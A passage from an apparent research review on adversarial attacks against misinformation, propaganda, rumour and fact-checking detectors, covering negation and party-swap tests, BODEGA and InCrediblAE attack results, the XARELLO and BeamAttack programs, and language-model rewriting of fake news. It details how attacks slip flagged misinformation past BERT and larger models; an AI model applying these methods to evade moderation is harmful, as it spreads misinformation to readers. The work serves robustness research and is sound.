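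Tests of this kind were rare. *SoK* (2023), a review of misinformation detection, found only one study of whole articles that had tested a detector in an adversarial setting. In that study, accuracy fell from over 80% to about 50%.

### Negation, party names and adverbs

Flores and Hao (2022), in *An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models*, tested two BERT detectors with three kinds of edit. They trained one on LIAR, merging its six ratings into two classes and counting "half true" and better as real. They trained the other on Kaggle Fake-News, a collection of headlines and articles from the 2016 US election. On unedited text, the LIAR detector was 57.5% accurate and the Kaggle detector 98.8%.

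The first edit was negation, in which a script added or removed "not" after verbs such as "is" and "should". For example, a headline saying the EU and Finland can help settle the Syrian conflict became one saying they cannot. The second edit replaced a politician with a random one from the other party, so that a statement about Donald Trump threatening to cancel Berkeley's federal funds became one about Elizabeth Warren. For this edit, Flores and Hao selected by hand only true statements that the swap would make false. The third edit removed intensifying adverbs such as "absolutely" and "completely" from fake statements, which should leave the verdict unchanged.

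| Edit | Correct response | LIAR: verdicts changed | LIAR: mean change in probability of "fake" | Kaggle: verdicts changed | Kaggle: mean change in probability of "fake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | opposite verdict (assumed) | 15.5% | +0.021 | 0.3% | −0.0001 |
| Party swap | "fake" | 20.0% | +0.052 | 4.0% | +0.014 |
| Adverbs removed | same verdict | 0.0% | +0.027 | 0.9% | −0.008 |

The Kaggle detector's label stayed the same for 99.7% of the negated texts and 96% of the party swaps. Its good result on adverbs is therefore weak evidence of robustness, since a detector whose label rarely changes after an edit will pass any test where the label should stay the same. Flores and Hao also raise this possibility.

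The mean changes are harder to interpret because negation should push true statements towards "fake" and false ones towards "real". These movements cancel out in an average, so even a perfect detector could have a mean change near zero. The party swaps don't have this problem because every original statement was true. A perfect detector's mean change on them would be close to +1, but the two BERT detectors had mean changes of 0.052 and 0.014.

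Flores and Hao suggest that the LIAR detector changed its verdict more often because LIAR's statements are more factual and less polarised. But a detector with 57.5% accuracy may give many statements a score near 0.5, where almost any edit can change the verdict. The 15.5% is therefore weak evidence that the detector responded to meaning.

Some of the unchanged verdicts may also belong to texts that the negation script didn't edit. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), which applies similar rules to evidence passages, notes that a rule can only alter a text in which it finds something to change, so it records which passages were edited. Flores and Hao don't report how many texts their script edited for negation.

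### Should the verdict always change?

Flores and Hao assume that an ideal detector would give a text and its negation opposite labels. That is right for a single plain claim, but most articles make many claims. Suppose an article counts as real only if all its claims are true. Negating one claim in a real article then makes it fake, but negating one claim in a fake article makes it real only if that claim was the only false one. A detector should therefore change its verdict when the original article is real, but often should not when it is fake. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025), a study of altered numbers, never tries to turn false claims into true ones, partly because a claim can be false for several reasons.

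Some labels have no clear opposite. The negation of a "half true" statement, for example, may also be about half true. If the label describes the outlet, as in BODEGA's hyperpartisan-news task, changing a fact in the article doesn't change the label. Quotations are also a problem because negating them misquotes the speaker. One edited headline quotes Julian Assange as saying that the source of some hacked emails "is not Russia". Deleting "not" makes the headline false even if Russia was the source, because he didn't say that.

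A negated sentence may also be something no news outlet would publish. *Detecting Manipulated Contents Using Knowledge-Grounded Inference* (2025) gives an example in which a language model turned a BBC headline about a singer's death at 70 into a statement that she "does not die at age 70". The researchers discarded the statement.

Ignoring the negation is correct in claim matching, which finds posts that repeat a claim fact-checkers have already reviewed. *When Claims Evolve* (2025) uses the claim that COVID-19 is only as deadly as seasonal flu. A post saying it is *not* as deadly as flu still concerns the same claim, so a matching system should return the same fact-check.

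The party swaps avoid most of these objections, which makes them the better evidence in Flores and Hao's study. But the wording doesn't show whether Trump or Warren threatened Berkeley's funds, so a style-based detector could pass this test only if it already had information about the event.

### Headlines on their own

There is little evidence on detectors trained only on headlines. *Fake News Detection* (2024) provides the most direct test, altering news titles by dropping, inserting and swapping words, rephrasing and negating. Dropping or inserting words caused some models to label real news as fake, while swapping and rephrasing mostly did little harm. The 7-billion-weight language models Llama 2 and Mistral were more consistent than BERT-like detectors. However, consistency isn't necessarily desirable when a title is negated. The models disagreed on "CDC confirms new treatment not effective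 against flu", and readers can't tell from the title alone which verdict is right.

*How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors* (2023) took detectors trained on titles and tested them on new fake titles that Grover generated from the bodies of articles. A BERT variant trained on COVID-19 titles classified 69.53% of the Grover titles as fake. Because the titles were new, this test measured how well the detector handled unfamiliar wording, not whether it would detect a changed fact.

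*VERITAS-NLI* (Shah, Shah and colleagues, 2024) did change the facts, using a small language model to falsify 346 headlines from outlets such as Reuters and the BBC. The model negated each headline, changed its numbers or names, or added noise. On the combined set of original and falsified headlines, BERT was right about 53% of the time and the best simpler classifier about 51%, against 50% for guessing. However, these detectors were trained on LIAR's political statements rather than headlines, and detectors trained on LIAR do poorly even on LIAR. The team's best system, which searched the web for related articles, reached 84.3%.

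Short statements can partly fill the gap. LIAR's statements are about as brief as headlines and provide as little context. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), a survey, lists several rule-based tests on FEVER, a collection of short claims that people wrote from Wikipedia. These statements are a reasonable guide to how detectors handle a changed name or number in a short text, but a poor guide to how they handle clickbait and other habits of headline writing.

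### Tests that supply evidence

Most recent tests of this kind give the detector evidence to check the claim against. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty altered the numbers in claims from fact-checking sites and left the evidence unchanged. In one example, a company's revenue becomes "fifty million dollars" when the evidence gives 5,000,000. Qwen3-32B, a language model with no training for the task, accepted 84% of the original true claims. It rejected only 59% of the claims when the researchers changed a number to a wrong value. When they replaced the exact number with a correct range, such as "between 20 and 30 percent" for 25 percent, it accepted only 62%.

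In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) show that ordinary training can make the first problem much worse. They trained the smaller Qwen3-8B on unaltered claims with evidence, then tested it on true claims and on versions their edits had made false.

| Model | Correct on true claims | Correct after edits made them false |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no training for the task | 86.4% | 62.8% |
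| Qwen3-8B, trained on unaltered claims | 95.8% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on original and edited claims | 93.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, no training for the task | 78.1% | 74.0% |

After training on unaltered claims, the model still labeled more than nine in ten of the falsified claims true, even though the evidence supplied with them contradicted them. Judged only by its accuracy on the original claims, the model would have seemed to improve.

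The figure for GPT-5.4 Pro probably understates its accuracy. It includes claims in which the researchers hid the number behind "#" symbols and counted the result as false, though such claims are arguably just incomplete. Without them, GPT-5.4 Pro's accuracy on the edited versions rises to about 87%, while that of the model trained on unaltered claims stays below 10%.

Training on edited claims largely solved the problem, but not for every kind of edit. When Aarnes and Setty left edits that switch between digits and number words out of the training data, accuracy on those edits was only 62.0%. As in BODEGA, the models received the right evidence and didn't have to find it.

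Negation remains difficult. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) negated general questions that current language models had answered correctly, and the models changed their answers in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases. *MedFabric* (2026), which alters single words in medical claims, found negation the hardest edit to detect. Swapping "with" and "without" leaves a sentence equally fluent, so the error can be detected only by checking the source passage, and the system misses it if it retrieves a passage about different patients.

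An image can also serve as evidence. *Decoupling Consistency and Conflict across MLLM Layers for Fake News Detection* (2026) tested two image-and-text detectors trained on PHEME. The researchers wrote descriptions of 100 real news images, then made 400 false versions by changing one detail in each, such as an object or an event. A fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B flagged 18.5% of the false versions, and a detector designed to find conflicts between text and image flagged 42.3%. Both detectors accepted all 400 versions whose edits kept the meaning. Replacing the images with plain grey ones reduced the second detector's average response to the false details by about 80%, so most of that response depended on the image. But the descriptions were artificial, and real posts often say things that their images can neither confirm nor contradict.

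### Changing the wording instead

Glenski, Ayton and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Deception Detection Model Robustness To Linguistic Variation*, changed the wording of tweets but kept their labels, which came from the news account behind each tweet. Their detectors received the tweet's text, counts of biased or subjective words, and the attached image. The edits affected only the text. One task was to separate trustworthy sources from propaganda and disinformation (54,500 tweets), and the other was to tell clickbait, hoaxes, satire and conspiracy theories apart (2,500 tweets).

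The team randomly replaced either 25% of the characters with homoglyphs or 25% of the words with their nearest neighbours in the network's embedding space. It tried three kinds of embedding (BERT, ELMo and GloVe) and several defences. The table gives the relative change in errors across the three embeddings, so an increase of 36% would raise an error rate from 0.40 to 0.54.

| Training | Three classes: homoglyphs | Three classes: words | Four classes: homoglyphs | Four classes: words |
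|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tweets | +33% to +36% | +37% to +38% | 0% to +52% | +5% to +53% |
| Half of tweets altered | −2% to +2% | −3% to −1% | +31% to +36% | +10% to +16% |
| All tweets altered | −1% to +1% | −21% to −5% | +30% to +32% | −7% to −3% |
| Vote of three models | +2% to +7% | −8% to 0% | +2% to +15% | +10% to +17% |

The voting system combined one model from each of the first three rows, using homoglyphs for the altered tweets. The defences worked well on the larger task, but the results on the smaller one were erratic. A low figure in the table can be misleading, because a detector that does equally badly on original and altered tweets scores 0%, so Glenski and colleagues also measured error rates on a mixture of both. The best defences were the three-model vote and a five-model version that added training on word changes.

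Word changes made the detectors less confident overall, but their confidence still clustered near 100% on text with homoglyphs. A moderator who reviews only low-confidence verdicts would therefore miss many of the errors that homoglyphs cause.

These edits were random and heavy, unlike those of attack programs such as TextFooler. A word's nearest neighbour in embedding space may also mean something different. Such changes in meaning didn't affect the labels, because the labels describe the account rather than what the tweet says.

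### How one cause can produce both failures

Labels of this kind help explain why a detector can miss changed facts and react too strongly to changed wording. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) treats an article as a pair (s, c), where s is the publisher's style and c is the content that makes the article true or false. In the widely used ISOT collection, the real articles come from one news agency and the fake ones from other outlets, so s almost determines the label. A detector's score can therefore depend mainly on s, much as RoBERTa partly learned to recognise outlets in NELA.

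An edit that reverses a fact changes c but barely changes s, so the verdict stays the same. The toy detector makes this error because it ignores "not". A harmless rewording can also reverse the verdict, because it changes s even though c stays the same. For example, the toy detector accepts the headline once "coming" replaces "approaching".

Verma's results support the first part of this explanation, although Verma didn't test edits. A simple word-based classifier had an F-score of 0.98 on ISOT even after duplicates and explicit source tags were removed, and 0.93 without its 1,000 most heavily weighted words. Detectors trained on ISOT were hardly better than chance at ranking false statements in LIAR above true ones.

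The two failures don't always occur together. If the style cues are spread over many words, a small rewording may not remove enough of them to change the prediction. This could be why nearly every edit left the Kaggle detector's prediction unchanged, whether or not the edit altered the facts.

Reducing one kind of failure can make the other worse. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) trained BERT to withstand synonym swaps when judging whether one sentence follows from another. The success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36% to 11%, but the share of antonym attacks that BERT failed to detect rose from 56% to 63%, presumably because it had learned to disregard small changes in wording. When they instead trained BERT to treat synonym swaps as similar and antonym swaps as different, both rates fell below their original levels, to about 26% for synonyms and 35% for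 antonyms.

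## Automated attacks on news, rumour and COVID-19 detectors

A hand-written edit tests only a change that a researcher thought of in advance. An attack program searches for changes that fool a particular detector, which is closer to what a persistent propagandist would do. Ali, Khan and colleagues ran such attacks on neural-network fake-news detectors in a black-box setting (*All Your Fake Detector are Belong to Us*, 2021). Koenders, Schneider and colleagues trained three detectors on statements collected by a search engine for false stories (*How Vulnerable Are Automatic Fake News Detection Methods to Adversarial Attacks?*, 2021). The best detector had an F-score of 0.84 at separating true statements from false ones. The team then used ten ready-made attacks to try to make false statements pass as true. Several attacks imitated typos, one changed names, numbers and places, and one deleted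 the least important words until the prediction changed. The team concluded that an attacker can bypass such detectors automatically.

Results like these were hard to compare because, as Przybyła and colleagues point out, almost every early study used its own dataset, detector and attack. A high success rate could mean a weak detector, a strong attack or an easy set of texts.

### Eight attacks on four tasks

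BODEGA made comparison possible by running eight attack programs on four detectors (the BiLSTM, BERT, and Gemma with 2 and 7 billion weights) in each of its four tasks. Each combination ran once untargeted and once targeted, for a total of 256 experiments. The table gives the untargeted confusion rates, averaged over the four detectors, with the average number of queries per text in brackets.

| Program | Hyperpartisan news | Propaganda | Fact checking | Rumours |
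|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 90% (910) | 72% (76) | 83% (153) | 62% (860) |
| Genetic algorithm | 81% (1,741) | 84% (887) | 77% (846) | 53% (2,605) |
| PWWS (thesaurus synonyms) | 79% (2,052) | 74% (132) | 69% (226) | 46% (1,107) |
| TextFooler | 77% (793) | 72% (62) | 70% (110) | 46% (654) |
| BAE (words suggested by BERT) | 60% (589) | 21% (33) | 53% (79) | 24% (311) |
| SememePSO | 40% (309) | 68% (100) | 65% (145) | 26% (330) |
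| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | 33% (391) | 26% (27) | 31% (54) | 19% (236) |
| SCPN (paraphrases) | 82% (12) | 54% (12) | 66% (12) | 41% (11) |

The paraphrasing program needs few queries because it doesn't use the detector's scores to guide its search, but it usually ruins the text. Among the other attacks, BERT-ATTACK changed the most verdicts in every task except propaganda, where the genetic algorithm and PWWS changed more.

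Some of the successful edits are tiny. In a sentence about hurricane damage in Puerto Rico, replacing "homes" with "houses" changed whether the BiLSTM classified the sentence as propaganda. In a fact-checking text, replacing a comma in the evidence passage with a question mark was enough to change the result.

The number of queries depends mostly on length, because a program that tests every word has more to test in an article or a thread than in a sentence. Length doesn't explain the confusion rates, though. Articles and threads are both long, but BERT-ATTACK changed 90% of verdicts on articles and only 62% on threads. Przybyła and colleagues suggest this may be partly because each post in a thread carries its own evidence. They add that tweets are very unlike the well-formed text BERT learned from, which makes the substitutes BERT suggests less suitable.

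The targeted results complicate this explanation. When the attacker only has to get correctly flagged misinformation accepted, rumour threads are no longer the hardest texts to attack. Averaged over the four detectors, BERT-ATTACK succeeded on 89% of them, compared with 85% of hyperpartisan articles, 84% of propaganda sentences and 76% of refuted claims. It needed about 240 queries per thread, down from 860. DeepWordBug, which misspells words, changed 24% of the BiLSTM's verdicts on threads overall, but 91% of its verdicts on correctly flagged rumours.

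So the threads that resisted attack were mostly ones the detectors had accepted or had wrongly flagged. Of the 415 threads in the attack set, 279 are not rumours, and a propagandist has no reason to get those labelled as rumours. The 62% figure fairly measures the detectors' stability, but it understates how easily a flagged rumour can be got past them.

The balance of the labels may explain the difference. Only about a third of the rumour texts and 29% of the propaganda texts are non-credible, and in both tasks BERT-ATTACK did better when it was targeted. It did worse when targeted in the hyperpartisan and fact-checking tasks, where the labels are split about evenly. A detector trained mostly on acceptable texts may default to "acceptable" once an attacker removes a few suspicious cues, but four tasks are too few to establish this. The rumour detectors were also at a disadvantage because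 they were trained on threads from five news events and attacked only on threads from a sixth, the Charlie Hebdo shooting.

Hyperpartisan news shows the opposite asymmetry, especially with weaker attacks. SememePSO changed 34% of BERT's verdicts on articles overall, but only 12% on correctly flagged ones. This agrees with Jin and colleagues' finding that it is harder to make fake news look real than the reverse. However, BERT-ATTACK changed about 95% in both cases, so a stronger search can overcome the difference.

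### Are larger models easier to attack?

BODEGA is best known for finding that newer and larger language models are often easier to attack than BERT. It bases this finding on the score of the most successful targeted attack on each detector. A higher score means the attack succeeded more often, kept the text closer to the original, or both.

| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
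| Hyperpartisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The BiLSTM, by far the smallest detector, is the easiest to attack in every task. Among the pretrained models, BERT is the hardest to attack in three tasks out of four. The largest gap is in fact checking, where the best attack scored 0.52 on Gemma 7B, 27% higher than the 0.41 on BERT. Przybyła and colleagues conclude that a smaller model may be the better choice where people have a reason to evade it.

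On hyperpartisan news, however, Gemma 7B was much harder to attack than BERT. The best attack scored 0.31 on Gemma 7B and 0.57 on BERT. It got 55% of the flagged articles past Gemma 7B, using about 2,300 queries per article, and 95% past BERT, using about 750. Untargeted attacks also scored lower on Gemma 7B than on BERT for news (0.45 against 0.60) and propaganda (0.44 against 0.50), about the same for rumours, and higher only for fact checking (0.58 against 0.53).

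Fact checking is also the task in which a changed verdict is hardest to interpret. BERT-ATTACK sometimes changes a detail that decides the label, as with the year of *Hannah and Her Sisters*, and BODEGA then counts a correct new verdict as a success for the attacker. Gemma 7B is the most accurate of the four detectors on this task, with an F-score of 0.97 against 0.94 for BERT, so some of its apparent weakness may come from correctly changing its verdict when such a detail changes.

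Misspellings avoid this problem because they rarely change which fact a claim states, and the larger models resist them much better. In untargeted fact checking, DeepWordBug's misspellings changed 58% of the BiLSTM's verdicts and 53% of BERT's, but only 9% of Gemma 2B's and 6% of Gemma 7B's. BERT-ATTACK's word substitutions changed 86%, 77%, 83% and 85%, respectively. Whether a larger model is more robust therefore depends heavily on the type of edit.

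How model size affects robustness also depends on whether the attack searches for edits that fool the model. *Fake News Detection*, the 2024 study that altered news titles, found Llama 2 and Mistral more consistent than BERT-like detectors when it dropped, inserted or swapped words, but it didn't search for the change that would fool each model. A larger model can be more consistent under such edits and still be fooled by a few that a search would find. These results are therefore compatible with BODEGA's, but neither study supports a general rule about size. BODEGA compares only one family of large models with BERT, and each of its results comes from a single trained detector.

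### The InCrediblAE competition

InCrediblAE tested what attackers could achieve if they concentrated on known targets. Six teams received the detectors and the texts to attack, and could query the detectors for scores without limit. The organisers ranked them by average BODEGA score over five tasks and three victim classifiers: the BiLSTM, BERT and an adversarially trained RoBERTa that the organisers revealed a week before the deadline. The entries and two reference attacks, BERT-ATTACK and DeepWordBug, produced 53,544 altered texts in total.

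The entries either replaced words or altered characters, and one team tried both. OpenFact, TextTrojaners and Palöri replaced words. SINAI substituted homoglyphs, and TurQUaz used a genetic algorithm to combine homoglyphs with spaces inside words. MMU_NLP tried both homoglyphs and word replacements. The table shows BODEGA scores against the BiLSTM first, then against BERT.

| Entry | Hyperpartisan news | Propaganda | Fact checking | Rumours | COVID-19 |
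|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | 0.89 / 0.91 | 0.65 / 0.68 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.84 / 0.65 | 0.72 / 0.72 |
| TextTrojaners | 0.91 / 0.85 | 0.70 / 0.62 | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.83 / 0.59 | 0.72 / 0.71 |
| TurQUaz | 0.62 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.46 | 0.79 / 0.74 | 0.39 / 0.22 | 0.58 / 0.57 |
| Palöri | 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.60 / 0.56 | 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.30 / 0.18 | 0.53 / 0.52 |
| MMU_NLP | 0.54 / 0.47 | 0.40 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.12 / 0.15 | 0.45 / 0.45 |
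| SINAI | 0.41 / 0.24 | 0.34 / 0.38 | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.14 / 0.12 | 0.26 / 0.41 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.60 / 0.53 | 0.29 / 0.18 | 0.50 / 0.42 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.41 / 0.22 | 0.29 / 0.28 | 0.48 / 0.44 | 0.16 / 0.16 | 0.33 / 0.27 |

The best entry in every column beat BERT-ATTACK by a wide margin, and OpenFact won overall. On news articles, OpenFact improved on BERT-ATTACK by preserving meaning better. Its altered articles scored 0.92 for similarity of meaning, compared with 0.64 for BERT-ATTACK's. It had little room to change more verdicts, since BERT-ATTACK had already changed 96% of BERT's. On rumour threads, OpenFact improved on both counts, raising the confusion rate against BERT from 44% to 78% and the semantic score from 0.43 to 0.86.

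The size of these gains in meaning calls for some caution. DeepWordBug got a semantic score of only 0.78, which seems low given that it altered less than 1% of the characters in an article. The older programs' scores on long texts may therefore partly reflect how the programs process text or how BODEGA pairs sentences, as well as the words the programs replace.

*OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024) describes how the winning team developed its method. On fact checking, BERT-ATTACK with adjusted settings changed 78% of BERT's verdicts. The rate rose to 97% when the team let it replace up to seven words and used a genetic algorithm on the texts where it still failed. Another program, CLARE, which can insert and merge words as well as replace them, reached 100%. The detector was the same throughout, so the 22% of texts that had seemed robust at first were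 robust only to that particular search. Any low confusion rate in BODEGA may likewise reflect the limits of the attack rather than the robustness of the detector.

SINAI finished last overall but had the best score against both detectors on fact checking. Its homoglyphs (look-alike characters) changed 97% of BERT's verdicts on that task, but only 14% on rumour threads, where one odd character has much less influence. The 97% result is arguably the competition's clearest evidence of a weakness in fact checking, because a look-alike letter doesn't change a claim's meaning for a reader, whereas human raters judged that the leading entries' word replacements had usually changed the meaning of the fact-checking texts.

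BERT was harder to attack than the BiLSTM on rumours for most entries, but the best attack scores on hyperpartisan news, fact checking and COVID-19 were about the same for both detectors. BERT's greater accuracy therefore gave it little protection against the strongest attacks, though attacking it took more queries. TextTrojaners needed about 940 queries per article against the BiLSTM and about 4,330 against BERT.

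### COVID-19 tweets

Of the five datasets, the COVID-19 one is closest to health misinformation on a platform. It is also the smallest, with 1,130 texts for training and another 595 to attack.

| Entry | BiLSTM: verdicts changed | BiLSTM: queries | BERT: verdicts changed | BERT: queries | BERT: semantic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTrojaners | 99% | 837 | 98% | 2,629 | 0.78 |
| TurQUaz | 93% | 103 | 96% | 103 | 0.62 |
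| Palöri | 99% | 111 | 96% | 201 | 0.57 |
| OpenFact | 91% | not reported | 91% | not reported | 0.82 |
| MMU_NLP | 78% | 149 | 82% | 142 | 0.58 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 84% | 127 | 74% | 162 | 0.60 |
| SINAI | 30% | 33 | 47% | 32 | 0.89 |
| DeepWordBug | 48% | 61 | 39% | 61 | 0.71 |

BERT-ATTACK, a program from 2020, changed 74% of BERT's verdicts with about 162 queries per text. OpenFact changed 91%. Three other entries changed between 96% and 98%, but OpenFact won on this set because its texts stayed closer to the originals. OpenFact didn't submit query counts, so its result shows that suitable rewordings exist but not how much effort it takes to find them. TurQUaz changed 96% with about 103 queries.

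All these rates are untargeted, so they overstate what a propagandist would gain. Of the 595 texts, 280 support a false claim and 315 don't. OpenFact changed about 541 verdicts. Even if it changed the verdict on all 315 texts that don't support a false claim, it must also have changed at least 226 of the other 280, or 81%. The same calculation for BERT-ATTACK gives at least 45%. But some of these changes may be corrections, where the detector caught a false tweet it had previously missed. Przybyła and colleagues don't report the COVID-19 detectors' accuracy on unaltered texts, so the number of corrections is unknown.

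The attacks may also have edited text that a real attacker could not change. Each item consists of a tweet and a particular false claim, because the label depends on that claim. Someone posting on a platform controls the tweet, but not the moderators' record of the claim. Lewoniewski and colleagues write that they modified the claim, the evidence or both. If so, an attack could succeed by changing only the reference claim, for example from "N95 masks block few" virus particles to "block many".

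The organisers' description of the COVID-19 data isn't conclusive, because it repeats their description of the fact-checking data almost word for word, including the statement that the evidence supports or refutes the claim. They don't say whether the claim could be edited. Until somebody repeats the attacks with the claim locked, the COVID-19 rates are best read as an upper estimate of what a poster could achieve with the same programs.

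### An attacker that learns

The attack programs described so far start afresh with every text, whereas a propaganda organisation that posts every day would remember what had worked. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Know Thine Enemy*, built XARELLO to imitate such an attacker. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually learns from rewards which ones work.

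An action here is the replacement of one token with one of 20 candidates suggested by BERT. If the edit reverses the verdict, the reward is 1. Otherwise the reward r is the distance by which the edit moved the detector's score in the right direction, so lowering a misinformation score from 0.95 to 0.80 earns 0.15. A network learns to estimate the value Q of each possible edit, including what it makes possible later:

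Q(text, edit) ≈ r + 0.5 × (highest Q available in the edited text)

The second term lets XARELLO choose an edit that achieves little by itself but sets up a better one. A program that looks only one step ahead would reject the first edit. XARELLO trains on separate texts from the same task for 20 rounds, then stops learning and attacks the same test texts as the other programs.

Practice helped XARELLO on short texts. In untargeted attacks on a BERT fact-checker, it changed more than 99% of verdicts with an average of 7.4 queries, while BERT-ATTACK changed 77% with 147. Without practice, XARELLO changed 86% with 74 queries, so about half of its reduction in queries relative to BERT-ATTACK came from what it had learned. Against a BERT propaganda detector, it changed 96% of verdicts with 30 queries.

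XARELLO struggled with long articles. It changed 58% of BERT's predictions on hyperpartisan news, compared with 96% for BERT-ATTACK. An article that fills the detector's 512-token limit offers 10,240 possible edits at each step, and during practice XARELLO could make only five edits before starting again. It therefore had few successful attacks to learn from.

Results on rumour threads again differed in the targeted test. XARELLO changed only 44% of BERT's verdicts on threads overall, but 88% of those on correctly flagged rumours. It got every correctly flagged rumour accepted by both Gemma 2B and the BiLSTM, using an average of 46 queries against Gemma 2B and fewer than six against the BiLSTM.

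These query counts exclude the queries XARELLO made during practice. For fact checking, it practised on 3,200 texts, made five attempts at each in every round, and needed a new score after each edit. Over 20 rounds, that takes at least 320,000 scores, even if every attempt succeeds with a single edit, and at most 1.6 million. XARELLO saves about 139 queries per text over BERT-ATTACK, so an attacker would have to alter about 2,300 texts to offset even the minimum, and the detector would have to stay the same throughout. XARELLO is therefore a realistic model of a large, patient organisation with a stable target, but not of a single user who makes seven attempts.

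Some of XARELLO's edits may also change the correct label. It learned to replace emotive words with neutral ones, so that "vicious comments" became "his comments" and "that type of injustice" became "that type of work". In the propaganda task, a loaded word may be the reason a sentence was labelled as propaganda. If an edit removes the only propaganda technique in the sentence, the detector is correct to classify the new version as non-propaganda.

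### A wider search

BeamAttack, the program behind TextTrojaners' entry, instead uses many queries on each text. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) extended an earlier program, also called BeamAttack, so that it can delete or skip a word as well as replace it.

TextFooler keeps only the best version of a text at each step. BeamAttack keeps the k best and tries b replacements for the next word in each, so a step takes up to k × b queries. Against BERT on fact checking, k was 10 and b was 30, so each step took up to 300 queries. BeamAttack searches until it has found several versions (usually ten) that reverse the classifier's prediction, and picks the one closest in meaning to the original.

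Across all five tasks and the three victim models from InCrediblAE, BeamAttack succeeded on 6,503 of 6,693 texts, or 97%. Its weakest result was 80%, on rumour threads against BERT. It replaced only one word in roughly 2,350 of the successes. In a thread about the Charlie Hebdo attack, it succeeded by replacing a web link with a full stop, leaving every word of the news in place.

Other successful attacks were useless as propaganda because no reader would take the resulting text for news. BeamAttack chooses whichever suggested words change the detector's score most, and it inserted "facts" in 559 texts and "advertisement" in 488. In a claim that the band Rage Against the Machine "stopped being together", it changed the quoted phrase to "stopped being pants". Such words are a clue to what the detectors respond to.

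Widening the search brings diminishing returns. In a small test on 30 propaganda sentences against the adversarially trained RoBERTa, keeping 10 versions at each step changed 93% of classifications and took about 530 queries per sentence. Keeping 100 versions changed all of them but took 16,500 queries. The BODEGA score rose from 0.44 to 0.55.

The next table compares four untargeted attack programs run against BERT. Each cell gives the share of verdicts changed and the average number of queries per text, excluding the queries XARELLO made during practice.

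| Task | BERT-ATTACK | TurQUaz | XARELLO | BeamAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 96%, 648 | 84%, 224 | 58%, 564 | 100%, 4,328 |
| Propaganda | 70%, 80 | 68%, 255 | 96%, 30 | 98%, 1,373 |
| Fact checking | 77%, 147 | 100%, 71 | over 99%, 7 | 100%, 1,391 |
| Rumours | 44%, 774 | 38%, 418 | 44%, 632 | 80%, 10,619 |
| COVID-19 | 74%, 162 | 96%, 103 | not tested | 98%, 2,629 |

No program has both the highest success rate and the fewest queries in every task. For short texts, an attacker can get a high success rate with around a hundred queries or fewer, but for rumour threads the only program here that changed more than half of the verdicts needed more than 10,000. A limit on submissions would therefore hinder some attacks far more than others, usually those with the highest success rates.

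An attacker who can train a copy of the detector could avoid the limit by running the whole search on the copy, but it is uncertain how well this would work. Przybyła and colleagues expect detectors built on the same language model to share weaknesses, so that attacks on BERT would also work on other systems that use it. *Know Thine Enemy*, also by Przybyła and colleagues, argues instead that an adversarial example works only on the model it was found for. That seems too strong as a general rule. But in Jin and colleagues' test on film reviews, a second network still classified at least three-quarters of the altered texts correctly, which suggests that most examples would fail on a detector other than the copy.

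## Rewriting by language models

A word-level edit that fools one detector often fails on another, but rewriting the whole text exploits a reliance on style that many detectors share. A language model that retells an article in a sober tone changes most of its style at once and, if it follows its instructions, preserves the content. The person spreading the story doesn't need to know which words most affect the detector's output, and may not need to query the detector at all.

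A synonym swap can damage one fact, but a rewrite of a 700-word article has many chances to drop, soften or invent one, so it is harder to be sure the result is still the same story. If the rewrite removes the false claim, a detector is right to accept the new version.

### Fake news in a newspaper's voice

In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) used GPT-3.5 to rewrite fake test articles in the style of CNN and real ones in the style of the National Enquirer, an American tabloid. The articles came from three collections, each half real and half fake. PolitiFact (450 political articles) and GossipCop (7,916 articles about celebrities) are the two parts of FakeNewsNet. LUN (Labeled Unreliable News) has 7,500 articles, divided between ordinary news and a mix of satire, hoaxes and propaganda.

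The table shows F-scores averaged over the two classes, before and after rewriting. A coin flip would get about 0.50, and a detector that gave every article the same label would get 0.33.

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.85 → 0.72 | 0.75 → 0.69 | 0.81 → 0.56 |
| RoBERTa | 0.87 → 0.76 | 0.74 → 0.71 | 0.82 → 0.52 |
| GPT-3.5, no training for the task | 0.70 → 0.42 | 0.56 → 0.40 | 0.80 → 0.60 |
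| Llama 2 13B, no training for the task | 0.63 → 0.33 | 0.54 → 0.26 | 0.71 → 0.33 |
| SheepDog | 0.88 → 0.81 | 0.76 → 0.74 | 0.93 → 0.86 |

The fall is steepest on LUN, probably because satire, hoaxes and propaganda each have a recognisable style that a detector can learn instead of the facts. Much of the fall seems to come from rewriting real articles in the style of a tabloid, which a propagandist has no reason to do. When Wu and colleagues rewrote real articles in the style of The Sun instead of the National Enquirer, RoBERTa's score on LUN rose from 0.52 to 0.68. Rewriting fake articles in the style of The New York Times instead of CNN barely changed it (0.54). The large drops therefore reflect how much detectors depend on style, and overstate how much fake news would get through.

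SheepDog, the last row of the table, is the team's remedy. It starts from RoBERTa and adds two new versions of every training article, both written by GPT-3.5. One is sober ("neutral" or "objective and professional") and the other lurid ("sensational" or "emotionally triggering"). Training then penalises the detector for scoring the versions differently:

style penalty = ½ × [D(sober, original) + D(lurid, original)]

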